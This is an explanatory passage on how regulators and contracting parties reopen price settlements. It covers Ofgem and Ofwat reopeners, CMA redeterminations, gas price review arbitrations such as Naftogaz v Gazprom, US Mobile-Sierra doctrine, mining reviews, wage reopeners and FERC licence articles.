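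Larger projects, between £1 million and £100 million, go to a separate reopener that only Ofgem can start. Cadent suggested raising the £1 million minimum, but Ofgem replied that companies would then delay projects or bundle them together to avoid using up their pots. Projects above £100 million can go to the reopener for decarbonisation and environmental policy. So Ofgem examines spending more closely as the sums grow, and does not examine each small project in advance.

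### Storm Arwen

Storm Arwen cut off power to more than a million customers in November 2021. About 40,000 had no power for more than three days, and nearly 4,000 for more than a week. Ofgem and a joint committee of government and industry reviewed what had gone wrong and recommended improvements. Ofgem was then preparing the April 2023 to March 2028 price control for local electricity networks, and included a reopener for the cost of carrying out the recommendations.

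All six distribution groups applied in January 2024, with 75 proposals between them. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Re-opener Applications 2024 Final Determinations* (2024) gives the sums below, in 2020/21 prices.

| Company | Requested | Draft decision | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity North West | £27.50m | £27.50m | £30.42m |
| National Grid Electricity Distribution | £61.38m | £18.17m | £24.34m |
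| Northern Powergrid | £34.79m | £20.06m | £29.85m |
| Scottish and Southern (SSEN) | £10.48m | £4.37m | £5.88m |
| SP Energy Networks | £75.90m | £7.60m | £21.76m |
| UK Power Networks | £56.70m | £28.50m | £37.39m |
| Total | £266.75m | £106.20m | £149.64m |

Ofgem turned down many proposals because it thought customers were already paying for the work. SSEN asked for tree-harvesting equipment that it had already requested for the same purpose in its original business plan. Several companies wanted more small generators, but Ofgem answered that the reviews had criticised how companies deployed generators and had found no shortage of them, and that it had told companies to examine their stock after the storms of Christmas 2013. It also refused all £41.4 million of proposals for customer welfare, such as food and support for vulnerable people, because they did not match the recommendations.

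Some refusals were provisional. Three companies wanted money to meet a revised standard, not yet published, on trees near power lines. Ofgem declined to pay for unknown requirements but offered to consider another application window if the new standard created extra work.

UK Power Networks, which serves London and south-east England, won funding for some of its rejected proposals by making them smaller. It had asked for £9.4 million to install 671 devices that limit how many customers lose power when a line fails. Ofgem rejected this in its draft decision, partly because the company had not aimed the devices at lines that storms were likely to damage. The company then confined the proposal to lines that ran close to trees and had failed in severe weather since Storm Arwen. It also removed every site where it expected to earn more than the cost of the device from Ofgem's ordinary scheme of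 rewards for fewer power cuts. Customers could otherwise have paid for the same improvement twice. Ofgem allowed the full £2.81 million for the remaining 200 devices.

The companies also persuaded Ofgem to allow overheads, which its draft had excluded. The final decision added 10.8% to the cost of qualifying projects. Electricity North West, which had not asked for overheads, received more than it had originally requested.

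Ofgem attached a separate condition to each project so that it can reclaim the money if the company does not deliver it. These conditions mattered most for 56 proposed links between neighbouring companies' networks, some of which existed only as desk studies. Ofgem provided the full sum requested for the links, although it doubted that the companies would build them all. Northern Powergrid objected to the conditions and wanted a simple increase in its allowance.

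### Cables to the Scottish islands

The same round included a much narrower reopener. When Ofgem set the price control in 2022, it could not tell which new cables the Hebrides and Orkney would need, because other bodies had not yet made decisions that would affect demand. It agreed that SSEN could return after reviewing the islands' needs, and the licence listed twelve subsea cables whose costs the company could raise again.

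SSEN asked for £46.28 million for three projects in 2024 and received £46.17 million. The largest project replaced a cable to Orkney that had failed in 2021. SSEN chose a cable only slightly larger than the old one, because a bigger one would have taken up to two more years and left Orkney at risk of losing its supply. Ofgem funded it but doubted that the company had given enough thought to the islands' long-term needs, and warned that it might take any resulting inefficiency into account in later funding decisions.

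A year later SSEN requested £158.6 million for six more projects under this reopener. Ofgem allowed £7.9 million in its draft decision and £77.2 million in its final one. It approved a cheaper alternative for the link between Islay and Jura. It held back money for a second phase in Orkney because a possible new link to Shetland might change the best solution. The reopener's narrow scope had made the 2024 decision easy, but it did not prevent disputes about cost and timing when SSEN proposed larger projects.

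In the 2025 round, Ofgem allowed companies a total of about £785 million of the £1,056 million they requested, in 2018/19 prices. Including later spending on the same projects, it put total allowances at £1,356 million in 2024/25 prices. It estimated that customers would pay £2,316 million over 45 years, 71% more than the allowances, including £350 million in interest and £516 million in returns to shareholders. Discounting the later payments brings the total back to £1,351 million. The estimate leaves out tax and assumes that companies spend exactly what Ofgem allows.

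### The halfway review in RIIO-1

Ofgem's first RIIO price controls lasted eight years, with a review halfway through. Ofgem decided in advance that it could use the review only to change what companies had to deliver if government policy had clearly changed, or to add requirements that customers or other network users needed. It could not use the review to take back profits.

In the review of the transmission networks, Ofgem withdrew money it had allowed for gas pipelines at Avonmouth, near Bristol, because National Grid no longer needed to build them. The limit on what a halfway review could cover was more contentious in local electricity distribution, where the eight-year price control began in 2015. Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, estimated in 2017 that Britain's energy networks were on course to make £7.5 billion in unjustified profit. Ofgem consulted on whether to hold a halfway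 review and whether to widen it to cover returns, and in 2018 decided not to hold one.

Customers lost the chance of an early price cut, but companies kept the incentive that the eight-year term was meant to give them. In the depot example, the company keeps 37% of the total value of a saving made at the start of an eight-year term if nobody reopens the price. A halfway review of profits would have reduced this to about 21%, the value of four years of the saving. Unlike Littlechild in 1995, Ofgem kept to the existing settlement, and it dealt with the length of the term at the next one by setting RIIO-2 for five years.

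### Ofwat's two tests

Water companies in England and Wales have their prices fixed for five years, but their licences have long allowed an interim determination, which resets prices before the next review. Ofwat's *Interim determinations* describes two kinds of change that qualify. A relevant change of circumstance is one that the licence lists, such as a new legal requirement. A notified item is a specific uncertain cost or revenue that Ofwat identifies when it sets prices. A company cannot claim for anything else, however expensive.

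The changes must then pass a size test. Ofwat ignores any change worth less than 2% of the company's turnover, and the remaining changes must total at least 10%. For a company with a turnover of £500 million, each change must reach £10 million to count, and the total must reach £50 million. Suppose four qualifying changes have the following values, measured as the licence requires.

| Change | Value | Counts towards the total? |
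|---|---|---|
| New treatment requirement | £27m | Yes |
| Shortfall on a notified item | £16m | Yes |
| Higher charges for taking water from rivers | £9m | No |
| New duty to monitor pipes | £8m | No |

The changes cost the company £60 million, but only £43 million counts, so the application fails. If the river charges had cost £10 million, the total would have been £53 million and the company would have passed. Ofwat would still have had to decide whether to adjust prices, and by how much.

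Ofwat's 2% rule addresses the accumulation problem that energy companies raised with Ofgem by letting a company add several changes together, but not dozens of small ones. The overall threshold is much higher than Ofgem's. A water company with £500 million of revenue needs changes totalling £50 million, while an energy network with the same revenue and a 50% share of overspends could apply to Ofgem over a single cost of £5 million, if one of the reopeners covered it.

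An application must reach Ofwat at least six months before the charging year begins in April. New prices normally last until the next five-yearly review. Ofwat can also start the process if lower costs would justify lower prices, and it must meet the same criteria as a company. Ofwat rejected Thames Water's 2013 request for a one-off increase of about £29 on the average household bill.

An unforeseen event outside the two lists can qualify through a separate route. Ofwat's *Substantial effect determinations* sets the threshold at 20% of turnover, or £100 million for the company in the example. Ofwat also asks whether prudent action would have avoided the effect. If a flood ruins a treatment works and costs £110 million, the company meets the threshold, but its application may fail if it had neglected the flood defences. If the company passes both tests, Ofwat changes its prices only if it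 thinks an adjustment is necessary given its legal duties. Companies can apply at any time, and Ofwat can use the same route to cut prices after an unforeseen fall in costs.

Like the cost-sharing rule in energy, but more bluntly, the prudence test leaves the company with a reason to prevent losses, because the company cannot assume that customers will pay for them. But prudence is hard to judge after a disaster, and a company facing a £90 million loss cannot claim by this route, however careful it was.

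### Ofwat's cost change process

When Ofwat set prices for 2025 to 2030, several large costs were still uncertain, including the cost of removing PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, from drinking water and the cost of expanding works to serve new housing. Ofwat therefore created an additional reopener for listed subjects, with applications in 2026, 2027 and 2028. Ofwat calls it the cost change process, but United Utilities' *2026 Cost Change Draft Decision* (2026) refers to it as a re-opener.

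Thirteen companies applied in the first round, asking for £4,285 million in total. Ofwat's *PR24 cost change process* (2026), published in August, contains the draft decisions. Ofwat removed £752 million because the work was outside the scope or the companies had not shown that they needed it, with lack of evidence accounting for almost three-quarters of that. It then cut only £143 million from the remainder, chiefly for poor choice of options or inefficient costs. It proposed to allow the other £3,390 million, but companies will lose some of this if they do not supply better evidence. Final decisions are due in December 2026.

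Of the total, £2,909 million falls in the current price control. The largest share, £1,247 million, is for ageing equipment, while £477 million is for growth and only £34 million is for PFAS. Ofwat now makes companies bear 40% of any overspend on PFAS and lets them keep 40% of any saving, up from 25% at the 2024 price review. Ofwat considers that companies now understand the work and its cost much better, so they can reasonably carry more of the risk.

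By default, Ofwat adds the spending to the asset value on which a company earns its return, and the company recovers it from customers after March 2030, so an allowance does not necessarily raise bills straight away. Only five companies would receive extra revenue before then, totalling £289 million. In deciding which companies would receive it, Ofwat considered whether they could finance the work and whether they were delivering what customers had already paid for. Southern Water's customers would see the largest increase, about £43 on the average bill in 2027–28. Northumbrian Water withdrew its request for early funding in July, noting that its work was behind schedule and that customers faced a high cost of living.

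The licence also limits what Ofwat can do. The process rests on Condition B, the part of each company's licence that deals with charges, according to Ofwat's *Cost change draft determination 2026* (2026) for South East Water. In 2026 that condition did not permit early funding for growth, so Ofwat's *Cost change draft determination 2026* (2026) for South West Water allows £10.3 million for growth, but the company won't receive the revenue until after 2030. Ofwat is consulting on a licence change that would permit earlier payment from 2027.

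Ofwat added a rule to stop customers paying twice for maintenance. Suppose a company receives an extra £50 million for ageing equipment and then underspends its original maintenance allowance by £30 million. With an equal split of savings, it would normally keep £15 million. Under the new rule it must return the full £30 million, because it had claimed that the original allowance was too small. The drawback is that a company that finds a cheaper way to maintain its pipes gets no reward until its savings exceed the extra allowance.

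Even with these safeguards, the draft decisions caused a political dispute. LBC's *Water bills to be cut by £240million by 2030* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said customers "cannot be treated as a blank cheque". He later announced plans for laws that would allow public ownership of failing water companies. As in 1995, the pressure came from outside the price control, but this time Ofwat had published in advance what companies could reopen.

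### Reopening a settlement or appealing against it

A reopener changes listed parts of a settlement after something has happened or become clear, and leaves the rest in place. In water, a company that thinks the settlement was wrong from the start can instead reject Ofwat's decision and have the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's general competition regulator, decide its prices afresh. The CMA must by law carry out this redetermination, and it appoints an independent panel to do so, according to its *PR24 Final determinations summary* (2026).

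Anglian, Northumbrian, South East, Southern and Wessex asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to redetermine their price controls after Ofwat's 2024 price review. They requested £2.7 billion on top of the £26.6 billion that Ofwat had allowed (Business Stream, *Your guide to the final PR24 determinations*). They received £463 million more, or 17% of their request (Oxera, *CMA PR24 water redeterminations*). The CMA also raised the permitted rate of return from 4.03% to 4.20%.

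Redetermination carries risks that an ordinary reopener does not. The panel can look at the whole settlement, and Northumbrian Water ended up with less revenue than Ofwat had allowed it. The process is also slow and demanding. The case reached the CMA in March 2025 and the panel reported in March 2026, when the first year of the new prices was nearly over. Ofwat complained that the companies had submitted so much new material that it could not answer every argument in the time available.

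A company can use both remedies. All five later applied for extra money under the cost change process, and Ofwat used the CMA's rate of return for their claims. Ofwat also makes routine corrections that fall under neither remedy. After each price control, it compares companies' final-year performance with its forecast and adjusts their future revenue. The CMA had to include some of these adjustments when it estimated bills.

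Energy companies have a narrower right of appeal. They must identify particular errors in Ofgem's decision, and the CMA can correct only the errors it finds. Some reopeners end in a change to the licence, and a company can appeal against that change too.

### Reopening in Australia and Ontario

Australia's electricity rules allow prices to be adjusted for unexpected cost changes during a five-year settlement. The rules list the events that qualify, including changes in tax and regulation, and the Australian Energy Regulator can approve others in advance, such as natural disasters. If an event raises a company's costs in a year by more than 1% of its allowed revenue for that year, the company has 90 working days to ask to pass the increase on to customers. If a listed event lowers costs by a similar amount, the company must tell the regulator, which can make it pass the saving on.

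For a network with A$800 million of yearly revenue, the threshold is A$8 million. A bushfire that costs A$20 million to repair would qualify, and so would a tax cut worth A$10 million a year. The duty to report savings is a useful addition to the British model. Ofwat can start a review when a company's costs fall, but the company usually knows about the fall first and has no incentive to report it.

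Ontario's energy regulator can review an electricity distributor's prices if the company's return on shareholders' money is more than three percentage points above or below the approved rate. For a company with C$400 million of shareholders' money and an approved return of 9%, the band runs from 6% to 12%, or C$12 million of yearly profit on either side. Because of the band, companies know roughly how much they can earn before the regulator can step in, which the British electricity companies did not know in 1995. But the trigger applies whether high profit comes from good management or a generous price, so a company near the top of the band that could save another C$5 million a year has a reason to delay the saving until the next settlement.

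## Who can demand a review of a negotiated contract, and on what grounds?

Regulators in Britain, Australia and Ontario write the reopening rules for the companies they regulate. In a negotiated contract, the two sides must agree on the rules when they sign, before either knows which of them will want a review. Disputes over long-term gas contracts have led to the publication of a few clauses and awards, which show what parties tend to choose.

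The usual gas clause began with Dutch exports from the Groningen field in the 1960s. Gas had no market price, so Shell, Exxon and the Dutch government linked its price to those of the fuels it would replace, such as gas oil for small users and heavy fuel oil for large ones. Arbitrators recounted this history in the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's *Separate Award* (2017), from a dispute between Ukraine's Naftogaz and Russia's Gazprom. The seller carried the price risk, while the buyer carried the volume risk because it had to pay for a minimum quantity each year even if it could not resell the gas. John Trenor, an arbitration lawyer, writes in Law Business Research's *Energy Regulation and Markets Review* (2018) that this minimum is 80–95% of the yearly quantity in most contracts.

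A buyer could accept a long-term gas contract only if the price let it resell the gas at a reasonable margin. The prices of competing fuels would change over twenty years, so the contracts let either side request a review, typically every three years, and go to arbitration if talks failed.

### Dates, market changes and jokers

In most Asian LNG contracts, a party can demand a review once a set date arrives. European contracts more often require proof that the market has changed, and many combine the two conditions. Under the 1995 contract between Atlantic LNG of Trinidad and a Spanish buyer, a party had to show a substantial change in Spain's economy and wait three years after its own last request. A request by the buyer therefore did not delay the seller's next request.

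According to McNair Chambers' *LNG Price Review Disputes*, a special trigger usually requires a significant change that was outside the parties' control and that they could not have foreseen. Arbitrators often also expect the change to last.

Some contracts also allow a limited number of extra reviews between the fixed dates. Wilson and Lowery call these jokers in *Pricing Complexity and Predictable Disputes*. Trenor gives the example of two over the life of a contract. A joker usually removes only the wait for the next fixed date, so the party using it must still prove that the market has changed.

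A joker is worth most soon after an ordinary review. Suppose a market shift costs the power company in the gas example $200 million a year, and the company may request a review every three years. If the shift comes one year after its last request, a joker saves it two years of losses, or $400 million. If the shift comes two months before the next request date, the joker saves about $33 million, and the company would do better to keep it.

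### Proving the change

A gas price dispute has two phases, which lawyers call the trigger phase and the adjustment phase. In the trigger phase, the party that wants a new price must prove that the trigger has occurred. In the adjustment phase, the parties or the arbitrators decide the new price.

A clause that requires a "significant" change in "the market" often doesn't specify the market, the period or the baseline for comparison. Under a contract for 50 million units a year, each dollar on the unit price is worth $50 million a year, so both sides can afford to argue over the wording. Other companies' contracts, which would show what comparable gas costs, are nearly always confidential.

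The arbitrators' choice of comparison market can decide the case. The power company pays $12 a unit. If arbitrators look at sales to power stations in its own country, where gas costs $8, the contract price is 50% too high. If they look at a trading centre across the border, where gas costs $10.50, it is only 14% too high, which they may treat as ordinary fluctuation. They also have to choose between the border price, the wholesale price and the price final customers pay.

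The period matters just as much. If gas in the home market cost $10.50 for eight months and then $8 for four, the year's average is $9.67, and the gap shrinks to 24%. McNair Chambers warns that the price on a single date may not represent the period and that an average gives a truer picture, but the parties will dispute the dates if the contract does not fix them.

Arbitrators measure the change against a baseline, which may be the position at signature or at the last review. Many clauses also refer to what the parties expected at that time, so a seller can argue that the buyer should have seen the change coming because it continued an existing trend. The baseline also affects the size of the remedy. Suppose gas was worth $9 in the power company's market when it agreed to pay $10. One method sets the new price at today's market level, $8. Another compares the $1 gap at signature with today's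 $4 gap and cuts the price by the $3 difference, to $9. The second method preserves the premium the buyer originally accepted, perhaps in return for flexible deliveries, and costs the buyer $50 million a year more. Naftogaz argued its case on both bases, calling them "end of period" and "delta of deltas".

### Resetting the price

Some contracts tell the arbitrators only to set a fair price. Others require them to reflect the change proved in the trigger phase, or to consider what other importers pay. Many add that the new price must "in any case" allow the buyer to resell the gas economically, assuming it runs its business competently. Without that assumption, a badly run buyer could get a lower price to cover losses caused by its own mismanagement.

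A loose standard can give arbitrators a lot of freedom, as Atlantic LNG found. Its contract tied the price to the European energy market because both sides expected the buyer to use the gas in Spain, although the buyer could also ship it to New England. Spain then opened its gas market to competition and prices fell. The buyer's successor, Gas Natural, sold all of this gas to New England, where prices were higher, and had landed none in Spain since at least October 2002. Atlantic asked for a price revision in April 2005.

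The arbitrators decided in January 2008 that the trigger had occurred. They kept the Spanish formula with a new base price, and added an adjustment for any quarter in which Gas Natural sold more than a certain share of the gas in New England. Neither side had asked for this two-part price. Atlantic, which had started the review, ended up paying Gas Natural more than $70 million for the period since its request. A federal court in New York confirmed the award. A company that requests a review may therefore end up with a worse price than the old one, proposed by its opponent or devised by the arbitrators.

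The contract also barred a new price from taking effect before the notice, or more than six months before the parties agreed or began arbitration. A party that gave notice on 1 January and began arbitration a year later would therefore lose the first six months of any improvement. The rule discourages a party from giving notice and then delaying the claim while the sum at stake grows.

### Replacing the oil link

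The most valuable disputes have concerned whether arbitrators may replace the price formula altogether. Luis Agosti and Boaz Moselle set out the usual oil-linked formula in Globe Law and Business' *Gas and LNG Price Arbitrations* (2020):

gas price = base price + B × (oil price now − oil price at the start)

B is the share of any oil price change that the buyer bears, most often 80–90%. With a base price of €20 per megawatt-hour and B at 0.85, a €10 rise in the oil price raises the gas price to €28.50. Until the late 2000s, reviews generally changed the base price and left the oil link unchanged. This works while oil and gas prices move together. Once they diverge, a lower base price closes the gap between the contract price and the market price only until the oil price moves again.

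After 2008, gas prices at European trading hubs, which are markets with published prices, fell below oil-linked contract prices. Many buyers could now buy gas at hubs, and they wanted the hub price in their contract formulas. In 2013 arbitrators gave the German company RWE a refund on its payments to Gazprom since May 2010 and added a gas market index to the formula. Critics objected that the parties had agreed to link the price to oil "for better or for worse", so the arbitrators had relieved the buyer of a risk it had accepted. The opposing view is that the parties chose oil because no gas price existed, and that a review clause referring to the value of gas allows arbitrators to use a better measure once there is one. Which view is right depends on the wording of each clause, and the public cannot check the wording of RWE's.

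Buyers won several of these cases. Edison, an Italian company, won price reductions worth €450 million from Qatar's RasGas in 2012 and about €300 million from Algeria's Sonatrach in 2013. By 2017, competition between gas suppliers set the price of about 70% of Europe's wholesale gas. Norway's Equinor replaced many of its oil-linked contracts with hub-linked contracts that have no such review clause.

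Hub pricing has not ended the disputes. Agosti and Moselle report that parties now argue over how far the contract price should be above or below the hub price, and over which hub price to use, since gas for delivery tomorrow and gas for delivery next year trade at different prices. On a contract for 10 million megawatt-hours a year, a premium of €0.50 is worth €5 million a year. The oil disputes involved larger sums, which suggests that a better index reduces the need for review.

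### Naftogaz and Gazprom

The Naftogaz case is unusual because the company published the awards, though with many passages blacked out. In January 2009, after a dispute that had halted Russian gas deliveries to and through Ukraine, Naftogaz and Gazprom signed a contract for 2009 to 2019 with a price linked to gas oil and fuel oil. Either side could ask for a revision if the fuel and energy market had changed significantly from what they had reason to expect and the contract price no longer reflected market prices. After three months of talks, either could go to arbitration.

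Gazprom argued that the clause gave Naftogaz only a right to negotiate. The awkward wording gave this some support, since it let a party "challenge" the other's actions without mentioning a new price. The arbitrators disagreed for two main reasons. First, the clause provided for a "final resolution", which would have added nothing to the contract's general arbitration clause unless it covered the price itself. Second, the companies had signed a contract for carrying gas across Ukraine at about the same time, and both accepted that its similar clause let arbitrators set the tariff. The arbitrators could find no sensible reason for the two contracts to differ.

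Gazprom also objected that Naftogaz had not properly justified its requests. The arbitrators found that a letter of April 2014 would not have been enough on its own, but Gazprom had entered price talks in July 2011 after two earlier letters. In the adjustment phase, the arbitrators replaced the price's full link to oil products with a full link to gas market prices, according to CMS's *Oil & Gas*. Both sides had used Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic as reference markets, and Gazprom had added France, Italy, Poland and Hungary. The arbitrators appear to have chosen German hub prices.

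Interfax-Ukraine reported that the decision cut the price by 27.4%, from $485 to $352 per thousand cubic metres, starting in the second quarter of 2014, and saved Naftogaz $1.8 billion on gas bought in 2014 and 2015. Naftogaz had asked for repayments going back to May 2011, but the arbitrators applied the new price only from 27 April 2014, when Naftogaz gave notice that it would go to arbitration. It got nothing back for the almost three years it had waited after its first request.

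The arbitrators also rejected Gazprom's claim for gas that Naftogaz had not taken, which came to about $29 billion for 2012 to 2015 alone. After they offset the remaining debts, Naftogaz still owed about $2 billion because it had not paid for some of the gas it had received. A Swedish appeal court left the award unchanged in November 2019, according to OGEL, an energy law journal.

The arbitration alone took three and a half years, under a contract that ran for eleven. CMS points out that the clause gave the arbitrators no criteria for the new price, so they used the proof of change to guide the remedy. That was reasonable, but a contract with a separate pricing standard could have produced a different result.

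Lawyers have proposed ways to make these cases quicker and more predictable. In "baseball" arbitration, each side proposes a price and the arbitrators must choose one of the two. If the power company proposes $8.50, the producer proposes $11.50 and the arbitrators think $9.80 is right, they will choose $8.50, the closer figure, so the producer has a reason to make a more moderate proposal. In "high-low" arbitration, the parties agree in advance on upper and lower limits for the result. Trenor found that neither method had become popular in the gas industry by 2018.

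### The disruption of 2026

The conflict involving Iran and the reported closure of the Strait of Hormuz from early March 2026 tested review clauses again. Brent crude passed $110 a barrel. Dubai crude, which is used to set prices in many Asian LNG contracts, rose 76% from its pre-war level, and European gas prices nearly doubled by mid-March, according to Mondaq.

A party whose review date fell in 2026 could ask for a new price without proving anything about the war. Parties whose contracts required a lasting change were in a weaker position, because the other side could call the price rise temporary, particularly after the ceasefire of 7 April. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European buyers also had to show that the market had changed permanently. In May 2026, with peace talks starting and stalling, neither side could be sure whether the change would last.

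Sharp price rises do not always open a large gap between the contract price and the market price. If an oil-linked price rises by 76% and the local gas price doubles from the same starting point, the contract price ends up 12% below the market, which would not meet the 20% threshold in the model clause. Many clauses also require arbitrators to look at similar contracts, and the war left fewer to compare because some were suspended or their sellers declared force majeure.

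### Contracts under a regulator's eye

In American wholesale power and gas sales, a federal regulator, as well as the two parties, has a say in whether a price can change. The regulator, once the Federal Power Commission and now the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), must ensure that rates are "just and reasonable". A seller may file a new rate with the regulator, which may also replace an unlawful rate after a complaint or on its own initiative. Over half a century, the Supreme Court has ruled on how these powers affect prices fixed by contract.

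The US Supreme Court's doctrine on this question began with two cases it decided on the same day in 1956. In *United Gas Pipe Line v. Mobile Gas*, a pipeline company had promised to supply gas for a cement works for ten years at 10.7 cents per thousand cubic feet. In 1953 it filed a rate of 14.5 cents with the regulator without the buyer's consent. The Court held that the right to file a new rate did not include a right to break a contract, so a seller could not escape a fixed price just by filing a higher one.

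In *FPC v. Sierra Pacific Power*, the electricity company PG&E had agreed to supply Sierra at a low price for fifteen years, at a time when Sierra had the prospect of another supplier. PG&E later filed an increase of about 28%, and the regulator approved it because the old price earned PG&E too little. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. It held that the regulator may release a company from a bad bargain only if the price harms the public, for example by threatening the company's ability to keep supplying, burdening its other customers or discriminating unduly. This decision and *Mobile* gave their names to the Mobile-Sierra doctrine, under which the regulator presumes that a freely negotiated rate is just and reasonable.

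Parties can contract around the *Mobile-Sierra* doctrine. In *United Gas Pipe Line v. Memphis Light, Gas and Water* (1958), the buyers had agreed to pay the seller's filed rate or any later rate that replaced it. The Court held that the seller had kept its right to file increases. The regulator can suspend an increase for up to five months. The seller may then charge it, subject to refunds if the regulator later finds it too high. Drafters can therefore fix the rate, so that it can be changed only under the public interest test, or let one or both sides seek a change under the ordinary test.

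In *Morgan Stanley v. Snohomish County* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a buyer seeking a lower price also faces the harder test. During the western power crisis of 2000–01, a public utility in Washington State had agreed to pay $105 per megawatt-hour for nine years, in a region where prices had historically averaged $24. After the market calmed, it asked FERC to change the contract. The Court held that a price well above the cost of production was not enough to defeat the presumption. But it sent the case back for FERC to consider whether the contracts would burden consumers in later years, compared with the prices available once the market was working again. FERC also had to consider whether unlawful manipulation by the seller had affected the negotiations, because the presumption assumes a fair bargain.

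Two years later, in *NRG Power Marketing v. Maine Public Utilities Commission*, the Court extended the test to challenges by outsiders. All but eight of the 115 negotiating parties had supported a settlement over payments to New England power stations. Some of the opponents argued that a presumption based on consent could not bind those who had not consented. The Court answered that the test already protects the public, and that a contract would offer little stability if outsiders could challenge it under an easier standard. Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, thought it wrong to make consumers meet a higher standard because of a contract that others had made.

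The majority applies the argument for regulatory commitment to private contracts. Customers pay the cost when their utility signs at a bad time. A federal appeals court had already called the public interest test "practically insurmountable" in 1983, so a buyer that wants protection should write a review clause into the contract rather than rely on the regulator.

### Mining agreements

Mining agreements may run for decades, and a government often signs before anyone knows how rich the deposit is or what the metal will sell for. *Periodic review in natural resource contracts* (Mandelbaum, Swartz and Hauert, 2016) examines clauses that require the two sides to meet at set intervals and reconsider the terms. Several Liberian agreements, for example, provide for a review every five years of whether circumstances have changed profoundly. Either the state or the company may raise a problem.

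Both the state and the company can have good reason to demand a review. Suppose a mine sells 10 million tonnes of ore a year at $60 a tonne, costs $500 million a year to run and pays the state a royalty of 4.5% of sales. The mine earns $100 million before the royalty, and the state receives $27 million, or 27% of those earnings. If the ore price doubles, the mine earns $700 million and the state receives $54 million, less than 8%. If the price falls to $52, the mine earns only $20 million and owes $23.4 million, so the company will ask for talks. Profit taxes soften both results. A royalty rate that rises and falls with the ore price would automatically fix much of the problem.

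These clauses typically oblige the parties to discuss changes in good faith but, unlike gas clauses, leave the old terms in force if the talks fail, so an arbitrator cannot set a new royalty. A state can still threaten to change its laws, and a company can threaten to stop investing. Regular reviews, if the parties use them, let them bargain before either needs to make such a threat.

The people with the strongest grievance about a contract may have no right to demand a review, as happened at the Panguna copper mine on the island of Bougainville in Papua New Guinea. The government renegotiated the mine's agreement in 1974 and provided for a review every seven years, but the reviews due in 1981 and 1988 produced no new agreement. Local landowners, who bore the damage to their land and rivers, were not parties to the agreement and could not demand a review. Sabotage closed the mine in May 1989,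 and a civil war followed. The conflict had several causes, including a movement for independence, so nobody can say whether a review would have prevented it.

### Wage reopeners

A union and an employer may agree on working conditions for three years but allow wages to be renegotiated after the first and second years. Under the American National Labor Relations Act, neither side has to discuss a change to a fixed-term agreement that would take effect before the agreement allows its terms to be reopened. Once the terms can be reopened, both sides must bargain in good faith, though neither has to make a concession.

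No arbitrator sets the wage unless the parties have agreed to one, so the outcome depends on lawful pressure. The side that wants a change must give sixty days' notice and tell the federal and state mediation services within thirty days after that. Strikes and lockouts are illegal until the sixty days end or the contract reaches its "expiration date", whichever is later. An employee who strikes before then can lose the Act's protection against dismissal.

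*NLRB v. Lion Oil* (1957) settled what "expiration date" means when a contract has a reopener. Lion Oil's agreement let either side propose amendments from late August 1951. If sixty days of talks failed, either could end the agreement with another sixty days' notice. The union proposed changes in August 1951 but never gave notice to end the agreement, and its members went on strike on 30 April 1952. The company argued that the strike was illegal because the contract was still in force.

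The Supreme Court ruled for the union, holding that a contract "expires" for this purpose on the date the parties may amend it as well as on the date it ends. It reasoned that unions would otherwise hesitate to sign long agreements, because they could reopen the wage but would have no means of pressing their demand. The Court also found that the strike had not broken the contract, since the union had never promised not to strike.

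A union that accepts a no-strike promise covering the whole term may find that its reopener entitles it only to negotiate, unless the agreement sends the wage to arbitration. The employer may lock workers out after a deadlock to support its bargaining position, as the Supreme Court held in *American Ship Building v. NLRB* (1965), and in general it may put its final offer into effect once talks have truly failed, if the contract does not forbid it.

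The table sets these arrangements side by side. Individual contracts vary, and the entries give the usual position.

| Contract | Who may invoke | Ground | Scope | Result if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, periodic review | Buyer or seller | The agreed date | Price and its formula | Arbitration, if the contract provides for it |
| Gas, special trigger or joker | Buyer or seller, a limited number of times | A significant, often lasting and unforeseen market change | Price and its formula | Arbitrators decide whether the trigger has occurred, then set the price |
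| US power or gas, fixed rate | Either party, an outsider or FERC | Serious harm to the public interest | The rate | The contract rate stands unless FERC finds such harm |
| US power or gas, right to file reserved | The party that kept the right, usually the seller | The new rate is just and reasonable | The rate | FERC decides, with refunds if the new rate was too high |
| Mining agreement | State or company | A date every few years, often with a major change in circumstances | Potentially any term, including royalties | The old terms normally continue |
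| Wage reopener | Union or employer | The agreed date, after notice | Wages, or other listed terms | Strike or lockout, unless the contract rules them out or provides for arbitration |

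## Can a licence be changed before it expires?

In the United States, section 6 of the Federal Power Act allows the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to alter a hydropower licence only by mutual agreement with the company that holds it, and only after 30 days' public notice.

FERC licenses most American hydropower projects that the federal government does not own, usually for 30 to 50 years (Kay and Cohen, 2026). Hydropower needs large investments, and long licences give operators some certainty, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. But a company that received a fifty-year licence in 1950 could keep its original terms until 2000, even though Congress passed the Clean Water Act in 1972 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973.

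FERC writes reservation articles into a licence when it issues it. These reopeners let FERC order certain changes later without asking for the company's consent again, because the company agreed to the articles when it accepted the licence. *Brief for Respondent Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2011) explains that if the licence reserves no power over a subject, FERC needs the company's consent to make a change. FERC's articles mostly concern how a company uses a river, whereas British regulators also change licences to carry out price decisions.

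### What FERC reserves

The table summarises the main powers in FERC's *Terms and Conditions of License for Constructed Major Project* (1975), a standard form for existing dams that affect federal land.

| Article | What FERC may order | Who may ask | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | More generating capacity or other changes | No one named | Economically sound and in the public interest |
| 12 | The rate at which the dam releases water | No one named | Reasonable rules for safety, power and other public uses |
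| 13 | Sharing the reservoir, for example for a town's water supply | Any person, company or public body | Reasonable use, with compensation |
| 15 | Facilities and operating changes for fish and wildlife | Secretary of the Interior or state wildlife agencies | Reasonable changes |
| 17 | Facilities for recreation | Secretary of the Interior or other interested agencies | Reasonable changes |
| 19 | Measures against erosion and pollution | Anyone | Measures that FERC finds necessary |

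FERC can also act on its own initiative, except under Article 13, which requires an application. All of these articles except Article 12 entitle the company to notice and an opportunity for a hearing. None of them sets a date for review or a numerical threshold.

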